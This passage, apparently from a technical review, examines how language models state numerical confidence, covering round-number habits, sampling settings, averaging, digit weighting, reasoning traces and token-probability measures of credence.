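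Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers, and its three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of the questions, and only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 stated 95% most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

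People also round to multiples of five, so the same habit in models might be harmless. Dai and Wang tested whether models were rounding sensibly by giving them unusual scales, such as 0 to 73 or 3 to 38. About a fifth of the whole numbers on each scale are multiples of five, and there is no reason to expect a larger share from a model that simply converts its confidence to the new scale. GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five in 94% of its replies on the usual scale, 77% on the 0–73 scale and 58% on the 3–38 scale. On the 3–38 scale, 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21% of those from the smaller Qwen3-30B were clearly outside the permitted range.

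So the models partly adapted to the new scales, but a strong preference for certain numbers remained. Dai and Wang attribute this preference to how often those numbers occur in training text. That is plausible, but their experiment is better evidence of the preference than of its cause. Sampling does not remove the preference either. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 still wrote a multiple of five 88% of the time on the usual scale.

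Ten identical replies of "95%" are weak evidence that a model has a stable credence near 0.95, because it may output "95%" for a wide range of credences, or by default when it has no credence at all.

Despite this habit, the models in Dai and Wang's study tended to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, with AUROC ranging from 0.74 to 0.88. A coarser scale helped slightly. On a measure where 1 means that the stated confidence uses all the available information about which answers are right, GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 with a 0–100 scale and 0.95 with a 0–20 scale, and the other models also improved. Each step on a 0–20 scale is worth five percentage points, roughly the precision the models were already using.

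### Rewording against resampling

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, stated confidence varied about as much across rewordings of the prompt as across sampled answers with the same meaning. With greedy decoding and ten versions of the instruction to answer, the average standard deviation of stated confidence was about 1 point on the science questions and 2 points on PopQA.

But these changes were very mild, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question", and they left the request for confidence alone. Larger changes to a prompt have larger effects, such as the 18-point shift between message positions. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rating the same partly finished solution gave higher confidence on average when the prompt contained additional context than when the problem stood alone. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling could not have caused the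 difference.

These studies used different models and tasks, so their figures don't give an exact ratio. They do suggest that changing the layout or the way of asking will often shift stated confidence more than repeating the same prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also reports that stated confidence can look better or worse than token probabilities depending on how researchers measure them, even when the answers are the same.

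Repeating one prompt cannot reduce this kind of error. Suppose that rewording a question shifts a model's average reply with a standard deviation of $s_w$, and that sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of $s_r$. If a researcher uses $m$ wordings and collects $n$ replies to each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_w^2}{m} + \frac{s_r^2}{mn}}$$

Suppose $s_r$ is 5.3 points, as in the Fight Club example, and $s_w$ is 6 points, which is also an invented figure. Ten replies to one wording then give a standard error of 6.2 points, almost all of it due to the wording. One reply to each of ten wordings gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Varying the wording is therefore a better use of ten calls, although it doesn't remove any bias that all ten wordings share.

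### Turning sampling off

The simplest way to remove randomness from replies is greedy decoding. In tests of open-weight models, *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that accuracy did not vary across repeated greedy runs, as expected.

Commercial systems set to a temperature of 0 can still give different replies to the same prompt. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums inside the network. The same prompt may therefore produce very slightly different token scores at different times.

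These differences matter only when the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. In the Fight Club example, "95%" is two and a half times as likely as the next most likely answers, so a tiny error could not change the reply. But a long text has many places where a near tie can occur, and one changed word can alter everything that follows.

Even when greedy decoding works perfectly, it gives the most common reply, not the average. The two are close for Fight Club, at 95 and 93.3, but they can be far apart. If a model has a 40% chance of stating 100, a 35% chance of stating 60 and a 25% chance of stating 50, greedy decoding always gives 100, while the average is 73.5. The greedy reply alone doesn't show that sampling would usually give 60 or less.

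Greedy decoding can also miss the most common reply if the model writes a number digit by digit. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of stating 85, and a 20% chance each of stating 91, 93 and 97. The first digit is more likely to be 9 than 8, so greedy decoding picks 9 and produces a number in the nineties, even though 85 is twice as likely as any of those numbers.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Lowering the temperature partway, to 0.5, is a compromise that moves the average Fight Club reply by only about a point. The replies agree more with each other because a lower temperature makes the most likely number even more likely, but they contain no additional information about Fincher. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that raising the temperature doesn't meaningfully improve calibration once a model always gives the same few numbers.

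Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. *Top-k sampling* always keeps the k most likely tokens, while the number that top-p sampling keeps varies with the prompt. Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With k set to 3, the Fight Club model can no longer output 80%, its least confident reply. The probabilities of 90, 95 and 99 become 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22, the average rises to 94.8 and the standard deviation falls to 3.0. Top-p sampling with p at 0.85 has the same effect. When a model's usual replies are high, its rare ones tend to be lower, so cutting them off will often make the model look more confident as well as more consistent.

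Keeling and Street prefer a temperature of 1 and no cut-off. These settings preserve the probabilities that the network learned in training, which makes them well suited to studying the report distribution. They also make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

The argument is weaker for chat models than for models trained only to predict text. Chat models' further training can concentrate the probabilities on a few outputs, and a temperature of 1 preserves that concentration. A model that has learned to write "95%" after almost everything will still do so at the recommended settings. Some providers also don't let users choose the temperature, so the recommendation isn't always practical.

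### Averaging

If the noise in each reply is independent, the standard error of an average of $n$ replies is the standard deviation of one reply divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For Fight Club, the standard deviation is 5.3 points, so averaging ten replies gives a standard error of 5.3 / √10, or 1.7 points. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 28 replies, and halving that takes four times as many.

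The table shows how far each method would be from the truth if the model had a credence of 0.85. The last column is the square root of the average squared distance, which includes both random error and bias.

| Method | Replies | Result | Standard error | Typical distance from 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled reply | 1 | 80, 90, 95 or 99 | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 95 | 0 | 10.0 |
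| Average of sampled replies | 10 | close to 93.3 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Average of sampled replies | 100 | very close to 93.3 | 0.5 | 8.3 |

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first ten replies. The benefit is modest because most of the error, even in a single reply, comes from the 8.3-point bias, which averaging doesn't reduce. Greedy decoding has no random error but is still the furthest from the credence. If the credence were 0.933, averaging would work very well.

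Averaging can also reduce the effect of a model's preference for round numbers. A model that states 90 on 40% of draws and 95 on the other 60% has an average of 93, a number it might never write. This only works when the replies vary, because if a model always states 95, the average is also 95 however many replies you use.

Jhang tried a form of averaging that needs only one call. The prompt asked for five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. Compared with asking for one number, this reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 model set-ups, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But the average could respond less to new evidence, by 13.7 points in the worst case. Each estimate depends on those the model has already written, so the square-root rule, which assumes independent draws, doesn't apply.

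### Weighting the digits

Someone who can see the token probabilities can calculate the average without sampling repeatedly. If the model writes each number as one token, they can multiply each possible number by its probability and add the results. For Fight Club this gives 0.1 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 95 + 0.2 × 99 = 93.3, which is the value the average would approach as the number of samples grew.

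Some models write one digit at a time. For these, Merdjanovska and colleagues propose weighting each digit by its probability:

$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

In the Fight Club example, the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.9 and 8 with a probability of 0.1, so the first sum is 89. The second sum is harder because the units digit depends on the tens digit. After an 8, the model always writes 0. After a 9, it writes 0, 5 or 9 with probabilities of 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22, for an average of 4.8. An exact calculation would weight both cases by their probabilities and give 93.3.

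Online services usually return probabilities only for the text the model actually wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore treat the two digits as independent and use the units probabilities that follow the tens digit in the reply. If the model wrote "95%", the estimate is 89 + 4.8 = 93.8, half a point too high. If it wrote "80%", the estimate is 89. The tens digit contributes most of the total, so the shortcut rarely causes a large error. However, the formula doesn't cover a third digit, so it would have to be extended for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which mostly states 100%.

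The method makes the confidence scale finer. On the film reviews, it turned Qwen3-32B's eight stated values into 630. Suppose a user wants the answers they keep to be at least 98% accurate and will pass the rest to a person. With the stated numbers, a cut-off that rejects 23.6% of the answers leaves 97.9% accuracy, and the next available cut-off rejects 39.7%. With the weighted numbers, the user can reach the target by rejecting 28.1%.

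### One report, four reports or weighted digits

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared these methods with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks. Besides AUROC and ECE, they used *AUARC*, which measures the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Higher is better, and random confidence scores got 0.652. Compute is relative to asking for an answer without a confidence.

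| Method | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| One stated number with weighted digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

Averaging and digit weighting improved AUARC by about the same amount, but averaging took four times as much computation. Digit weighting is therefore more efficient when token probabilities are available. Many commercial services don't provide them, so their users have to rely on stated numbers or repeated sampling.

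Averaging the confidences from four replies sampled at a temperature of 1 ranks answers somewhat better than using the confidence from the single most likely reply, produced by greedy decoding. The improvement doesn't come from removing sampling noise, because greedy decoding has none. A researcher who currently samples only one confidence per question might therefore gain more from averaging. Each of the four replies also contained its own answer, so some averages mix confidence in different answers to the same question.

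Much of the gain on AUARC seems to come from the finer scale. When hundreds of answers share a confidence of 95%, a user can't reject only the worst of them. Merdjanovska and colleagues count this against a method by holding the accuracy constant until the next cut-off that exists. Other researchers often draw a straight line between the cut-offs, which gives a method credit for cut-offs it doesn't have. Scored that way, single numbers got 0.758 and the average of four got 0.741.

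Neither method made a real difference to calibration. Averaging left Qwen3-32B's ECE almost unchanged and moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.184 to 0.187. We would expect this if the overconfidence lies in the report distribution itself, because averaging more replies estimates that distribution's mean more precisely but doesn't remove any bias. A researcher who knows which answers were right can learn a correction and apply it to later replies. This adjusts the stated confidences to match the model's accuracy, which may differ from its credence.

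## What changes when the model reasons before stating its confidence?

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they give an answer and a confidence. Keeling and Street say in a footnote that their argument extends to methods that use chain of thought, because the number a model states after reasoning is still one of several it could have stated, each with some probability.

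When a model reasons before stating its confidence, most of the randomness moves to an earlier stage. A model that answers directly picks its stated confidence in one or two random draws. A model that reasons first also samples every token of its trace, which can be very long. In *Reasoning Shift*, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B wrote almost 29,000 tokens on average for each olympiad mathematics problem. An early draw can determine whether the model tries algebra or geometry, or whether it considers a rival answer, and everything after that depends on it. By the end of the trace, the number the model will state as its confidence may be nearly fixed.

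### Variation within and between traces

Let $x$ be the prompt, $t$ a complete trace and $r$ a stated confidence. The report distribution is then a sum over every trace the model could write:

$$P(r \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, t)$$

The first factor is the probability of the trace, which is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The second is the probability of stating $r$ after that trace. There are far too many possible traces to compute the whole sum. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can calculate the second factor for any one trace, but has to estimate the sum by drawing new traces.

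The variance of the stated confidence splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \underbrace{E_t\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid t)\big]}_{\text{within traces}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(E[r \mid t]\big)}_{\text{between traces}}$$

The variation in stated confidence within a trace comes from sampling the final number after the trace is written. The variation between traces arises because different traces lead to different numbers on average.

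Suppose a model reasons about who directed Fight Club before stating its confidence. In 70% of its traces, the reasoning mentions the opening credits and the stated confidence is 95%. In the other 30%, the reasoning mentions a second director without ruling him out, and the stated confidence is 60%. The average is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5, a number that no trace states. The variance between traces is 0.7 × 0.3 × 35² = 257, so the standard deviation is 16 points, about three times as large as for the model that answered the Fight Club question directly. Each trace leads to only one number, so the variance within traces is zero and the standard deviation stays at 16 points even if the software picks the final number greedily.

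If the final number also varies within each trace, with the same 5.3-point standard deviation as the direct replies, the total standard deviation rises only to 16.9, and about 90% of the variance still lies between traces. A researcher who kept one trace and sampled the last number 100 times would get a very precise average of about 95 or about 60, depending on the trace. Estimating the overall average to within a standard error of 1 point would take about 285 new traces, compared with 28 direct replies.

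Greedy decoding of the whole trace would hide this variation. It also may not give the more common number, because choosing the most likely token at each step can produce one of the 30% of traces that end in 60.

It is less clear how large the two parts are in real models. *ODAR* (2026) applies the same split to how improbable the model's output is, and assumes that differences between reasoning paths dominate. Jhang's measurements of entropy after reasoning cover only the part within traces, which isn't always zero. Two other papers give indirect evidence that traces differ a lot. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025), models' outputs varied more in both length and probability when they wrote a trace than when they didn't. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 may solve a problem with a short, efficient trace in one sample and a long, inefficient one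 in the next, while the length of Qwen3's traces is more consistent. None of these papers measures the split for stated confidence.

### Does reasoning reveal a credence or form one?

What the variation between traces means for the argument depends on when the model acquires its credence.

One possibility is that the credence exists before the model starts writing, and the trace helps the model report it. If the credence is 0.85, a reply of 95 is too high, a reply of 60 is much too low, and the average over many traces is about right. On this view, reasoning would add many more random steps that could move the report away from the credence, which strengthens the argument. Keeling and Street seem to hold a similar view, since they say a model's credences would presumably be encoded in its weights, which don't change while the model writes.

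The other possibility is that the model forms its credence by reasoning. Someone who wonders whether they locked the front door may remember turning the key, or may remember the phone ringing as they left. They will be more confident in the first case, but they can report their confidence accurately in both. Similarly, a model might have a credence of 0.95 after one trace and 0.60 after another. Which credence it forms depends on chance, but a model that states 95 in the first case and 60 in the second has reported its credence correctly both times. The average of 84.5 is taken over the credences the model might form, and none of them need be close to it.

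If reasoning forms the credence, the sampling argument is much weaker, because it applies only to variation in the final number within a given trace, and picking that number greedily removes this variation. Whether or not reasoning forms the credence, someone still has to show that a credence exists at the end of the trace and influences the number.

The fact that a model's weights stay fixed while it reasons doesn't show which view is right. People can change their minds during a minute's thought even though their long-term memory stays roughly the same. A model's weights also determine how it responds to each reasoning trace, so a credence that depends on the trace depends on the weights too.

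*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning from confidence stated afterwards. The first should reflect how likely the model is to solve the problem across all the traces it might write, and the second should reflect whether this particular answer is right. If the model's confidence after reasoning always equalled its real chance of being right, its chance beforehand would be the average of that confidence over traces, which is 84.5% in the example. So a model could state 84% beforehand and then 95% or 60% afterwards without contradicting itself.

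In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that a model's confidence changes as it reasons. They interrupted a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, at each point in a trace and made it give an answer and a confidence immediately. In one example, they asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, and the model correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose after the model wrote that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again when the model dismissed Pericles.

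This fits the idea that reasoning forms a credence better than the idea that it reveals a fixed one. It isn't decisive, because everything in the trace came from the model, which may have been gradually retrieving what it already had. Still, a researcher who wants to measure a reasoning model's credence has to specify when to measure it.

### Averaging over several traces

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of averaging stated confidence over several complete runs. They used three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other sciences and related subjects, and six in the humanities, which here include law and business. For every question they sampled ten runs at each model's recommended settings, with a temperature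 of 1 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for the others. Each run produced a new trace, answer and confidence.

To see what a user with eight runs would get, they picked eight of the ten runs at random, found the most common answer, and averaged the confidence stated in the runs that gave it. They then measured how well this average separated right answers from wrong ones, and repeated this with many random picks. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

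| Field | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| STEM without mathematics | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |

Averaging helped in every field, and outside mathematics nearly all of the gain came from the first five runs. The gain in mathematics is the least certain because one of the three tasks had only 60 competition problems. AUROC on that task rose from 0.664 to 0.817, with wide margins of error. On the other two tasks, average AUROC rose from 0.737 to 0.812, a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 10.1 across all three. In law, averaging raised AUROC only from 0.574 to 0.594. Averaging can recover little when a model's confidence contains almost no information about which answers are right.

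We would expect these gains if single reports are noisy, because averaging makes random error less likely to give a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one. If the model always gave the same answer and the same confidence for a given question, eight runs would be no better than one.

A simple model gives a sense of how much noise there might be. Suppose that right answers have an average confidence $d$ points higher than wrong ones, that long-run confidence varies from question to question within each group with a standard deviation of $s_q$, and that each run adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $s_e$. If everything follows a bell curve, the AUROC for an average of $n$ runs is

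$$\text{AUROC}_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\,(s_q^2 + s_e^2/n)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To match the STEM scores for one run and eight runs, noise has to account for just under two-fifths of the variance within each group. The formula then predicts 0.761 for two runs and 0.778 for five, and the actual scores were 0.758 and 0.779. The humanities scores fit about as well, with a similar share of noise. The estimate is rough, because it treats a mixture of models and tasks as if it were a single one.

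Every run drew a new trace and a new final number, so the experiment can't show how much of the noise in this estimate came from sampling the number and how much came from traces that led to different conclusions. Separating the two would require sampling the final number several times from each trace and then comparing the traces.

The most common answer across eight runs is often more accurate than a single answer, so the AUROC for eight runs is computed on a partly different set of right and wrong answers. Del and colleagues also left out the confidence from runs that reached a minority answer, which removes some of the disagreement between traces before averaging. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better answers or from this selection rather than from less noise in the confidence.

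Del and colleagues did hold the traces fixed in one side experiment, but they varied the instructions, not the random draw. The model read a finished trace in a second pass and rated its confidence. In mathematics, AUROC was 0.738 when the model was told to check the steps, 0.704 when it was simply asked for a confidence, and 0.676 when it was told to look for hedging words. So the stated confidence depends on the instructions even after the reasoning is complete.

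### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base, using six sets of questions. The models chose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". In 33 of the 36 comparisons the reasoning model did better on ECE, on AUROC and on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. (The tables give two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical figures on every dataset. This is probably a copying error, so the true count may be slightly different.)

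Higher accuracy explains at most part of the improvement. On a set of trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 73% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 72%, but the reasoning model's ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the other. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges. On another set, GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but still had better calibration and discrimination.

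To find out what in the trace mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on the trivia questions:

| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit discussion of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
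| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Accuracy hardly changed between the four versions with a trace, so the edits affected confidence much more than answers. This is good evidence that the content of the trace influences the stated confidence. Removing the alternatives harmed calibration most, while removing the model's assessment of its own confidence made little difference.

The experiment doesn't show that the trace works by changing a credence. A stranger who read a trace with all the doubts removed would also be too confident in its conclusion, and the model may be judging the text in the same way. For example, deleting hedges like "maybe" made the model more overconfident, even though the argument in the trace stayed much the same.

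The improvement in calibration also depended on the format. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain probability instead of one of ten ranges, the reasoning models were still better at telling right answers from wrong ones in all eight comparisons. But R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on the trivia questions rose to 0.184, barely better than its counterpart's 0.195, and on the other factual dataset three of the four reasoning models were no better calibrated than their counterparts. Reasoning seems to improve discrimination more reliably than calibration.

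Most of these results come from greedy decoding, so they describe one trace per question. In a check with sampling, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on the trivia questions averaged 0.070 and varied by only 0.001 between five runs. The model's confidence on a single question could still vary considerably between runs, because these differences largely average out over 1,000 questions.

### Evidence that reasoning inflates confidence

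Other researchers have found that more reasoning makes models too confident, particularly when they don't know the answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looks at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. On these questions, expected calibration error (ECE) measures how confident the model is in its wrong answers. Between the low and high effort settings, ECE rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude.

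An example in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) suggests how this can happen. A gpt-oss-20b trace began with "maybe in 2005" and ended "fairly sure" of that year, which was wrong. In such traces the model often makes up details that support its first guess, then builds on them. The apparent checking adds no evidence, because the model produced both the guess and its support.

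Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they raised the limit on its reasoning tokens. But the model's task was to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A model can overestimate how sure scientists are without being overconfident in its own answers, so this is weak evidence about the confidence models state in their own answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a benchmark built from prediction markets, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort was worse calibrated than simpler models, but those models differ from it in much besides the amount of reasoning.

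*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports results in the opposite direction for problems with many solutions, where a model can easily stop too soon and believe it has found them all. Models that reasoned briefly stayed very confident as the problems got harder, while those that reasoned at length became less confident. Changing the temperature made little difference.

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas the less favourable studies mostly compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues made models reason past their normal stopping point by adding "Wait," to the trace, calibration didn't reliably improve either. The kind of question probably matters too, because further reasoning can uncover a missed solution or an arithmetic slip but can't supply a date the model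 never learned.

Reasoning more clearly inflates a different measure, the probability of the answer's tokens. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. By the end of a reasoning trace, the model has usually already named its answer, so the probability of repeating it is high whether or not it's right. Welch and colleagues tested this explanation by masking every mention of the answer in the trace. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. In one experiment, the score was 0.50 without reasoning, 0.14 with it, and 0.48 with the mentions masked. Masking the same number of random tokens instead raised the score only to 0.21.

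Welch and colleagues did not find the same systematic increase in stated confidence, which they measured by asking the model whether its answer was correct and taking the probability of "yes". Reasoning made this score more useful on visual mathematics and much less useful on identifying pet breeds.

### Does the number follow the trace?

If a model forms a credence by reasoning and then reports it, doubts in the trace should usually lower the stated confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured the confidence of two image-and-text models just before and just after each expression of hesitation in the trace, and found no systematic drop in either model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two values were within 0.02 of each other 78.5% of the time for Qwen3-VL and 49% of the time for VL-Calibration. In one case, a model expressed hesitation six times, reached a wrong answer and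 gave its confidence as 9 out of 10.

This is hard to reconcile with the edited traces, where removing hedges and alternatives had large effects. But the models differ, and so does the size of the change to the trace. A single "wait" may be little more than a habit of style, while deleting every alternative leaves a trace that argues for only one answer. The safest reading is that stated confidence depends on the overall course of a trace in some models, and often doesn't change with individual expressions of doubt.

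A model's stated confidence can also change while its reasoning trace stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* took Qwen3-32B's traces on mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model rate its confidence using greedy decoding. With only the problem in the prompt, 62% of the traces got the highest rating, "Almost certain". With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem, 90% of the same traces got that rating. The effect was smaller on a numerical scale, where the share with the top score of 99 rose from 86% to 90%.

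Irrelevant text also changes which traces the model writes. On the same problems, a long extract from Shakespeare's *Coriolanus* cut the average trace of the newer Qwen3.5-27B from about 8,000 tokens to 3,800. So the context affects both the probability of each trace and the probability of each number after it, which are the two factors in the sum over traces. If each trace produces a credence that the model then reports, either the extract makes the model more confident in its algebra, or something other than the credence changes the number.

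## Do stated confidences agree with answer frequencies and token probabilities?

When a model's stated confidence changes but the evidence for its answer doesn't, a researcher needs another measure of confidence to compare it with. One common choice is *answer consistency*, the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer. The other is *token probability*, which comes from the network's output before any sampling. It can be the probability of the tokens that make up the answer, or it can be *P(True)*, the probability of the word "True" when a prompt shows the answer and asks whether it is true or false.

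### A stated 95% and 60 answers in 100

Suppose a model states that it is 95% sure that David Fincher directed Fight Club, but writes "David Fincher" in only 60 of 100 samples. Chance can't explain the gap, since the standard error of a 60% share in 100 samples is 4.9 points. Several other explanations remain:

- The stated number is too high. The model has a credence of about 0.6 and writes "95%" out of habit.
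- The software counted one answer as several. In another 35 samples the model wrote "Fincher" or "It was David Fincher", which don't match "David Fincher" exactly.
- The sampling settings spread the answers out. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 Fincher has a probability of 0.95 and 50 other names share the rest equally. At a temperature of 1.6, Fincher's share falls to 59%.
- The model's credence differs between samples. It reasons first, and in 60 traces it settles on Fincher and becomes 95% sure. In the other 40 it settles on someone else.
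- Neither number reflects a credence, and both imitate patterns in human text.

Some questions also have several right answers. If someone asks for a film by Fincher, the model may write "Seven" in 40 of 100 samples, "Fight Club" in 35 and "Zodiac" in 25. The consistency of its most common answer is then 40%, yet its confidence that Fincher directed each film could be 100%.

### Why answer frequency is not simply the credence

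A person who is 60% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and who wants to be right, will answer "Fincher" every time. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* argues formally that an agent that gains only from correct answers should always give the one it thinks most probable. A model that behaved this way would have an answer consistency of 100% whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99. Treating answer frequency as a credence therefore requires sampling faithfulness, meaning that the model guesses in proportion to its beliefs.

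Chat models often fail to match the answer frequencies that a prompt specifies. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to output A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3. It output A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. Over five such tasks, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.52 for the sampled answers and 0.03 for the descriptions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

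The training that turns a text predictor into a chat model seems to make this worse. In OLMo-2, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, the average distance rose from 0.24 before that training to 0.44 after it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found an even larger error in a small Qwen model. For a coin that should land heads with a probability of 0.005, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. The error is in the token probabilities themselves, so changing the sampling settings can't do much to correct it.

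These experiments supply the distribution in the prompt, so they don't measure a model's own uncertainty about a fact. But they show that a model can represent a 70/30 split and still give the same answer every time. A chat model's answer consistency could therefore be much higher than its credence, and varied wording or a high temperature could make it much lower.

Repeated answers can also agree because of how a question is laid out. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined repeated answers to GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and found that part of the agreement reflected the position of an option rather than its content. A model that favours the letter C will answer consistently even when it is uncertain about the science.

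### From token probabilities to credences

Token probabilities avoid the noise of repeated sampling, but they belong to tokens, whereas a credence belongs to a proposition. Keeling and Street consider three *bridge principles* that might connect them. To see how they work, suppose we ask "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the next token has these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
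|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely" | 0.17 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.08 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "Unsure" | 0.03 |
| Irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

The *simple* principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.55. It fails because "yes" and "Sure" express the same attitude as "Yes", so a model that switched from "Yes" to "yes" would seem to lose confidence in Fincher even though its attitude hadn't changed.

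The *additive* principle adds up the probabilities of all the words that mean yes, which gives a credence of 0.72 that Fincher directed the film. The same method applied to the denial gives a credence of 0.08 that he did not. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the two credences should total 1, but they total 0.80.

The *normalised* principle is Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which divides the figure for yes by the total for yes and no, giving a credence of 0.90 here. Keeling and Street object that it ignores "Probably" and "Unsure", which also express attitudes to the question. For example, a model that gave 0.09 to yes, 0.01 to no and 0.90 to "Unsure" would also get a credence of 0.90.

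Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. We could include the hedged words by counting "Probably" as 70% assent and "Unsure" as 50%, which would make the credence in the example 0.86, but nothing in the model justifies those percentages.

These objections matter less if the prompt allows only "True" or "False". With 0.90 on "True" and 0.09 on "False", the three principles give 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91. Keeling and Street's other objection still applies, because rewording the question, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", can change the probabilities. Anyone who reads the credence from one wording has to justify choosing that wording.

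### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the surrounding text. They asked five open-weight models questions from four datasets, using a prompt that requested a short guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed the text before the answer.

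The token score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long answers don't score low merely because they are long. If "David" has a probability of 0.9 and "Fincher" then has 0.99, the product is 0.89 and the geometric mean is 0.94. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC of token score |
|---|---|---|
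| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.568 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.56 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.73 | 0.757 |

The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.702 throughout, so stated confidence looks better than token probability if a researcher reads the probabilities after the bare question, and worse if they are read after the prompt that produced the answer. The choice of prompt clearly changed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE.

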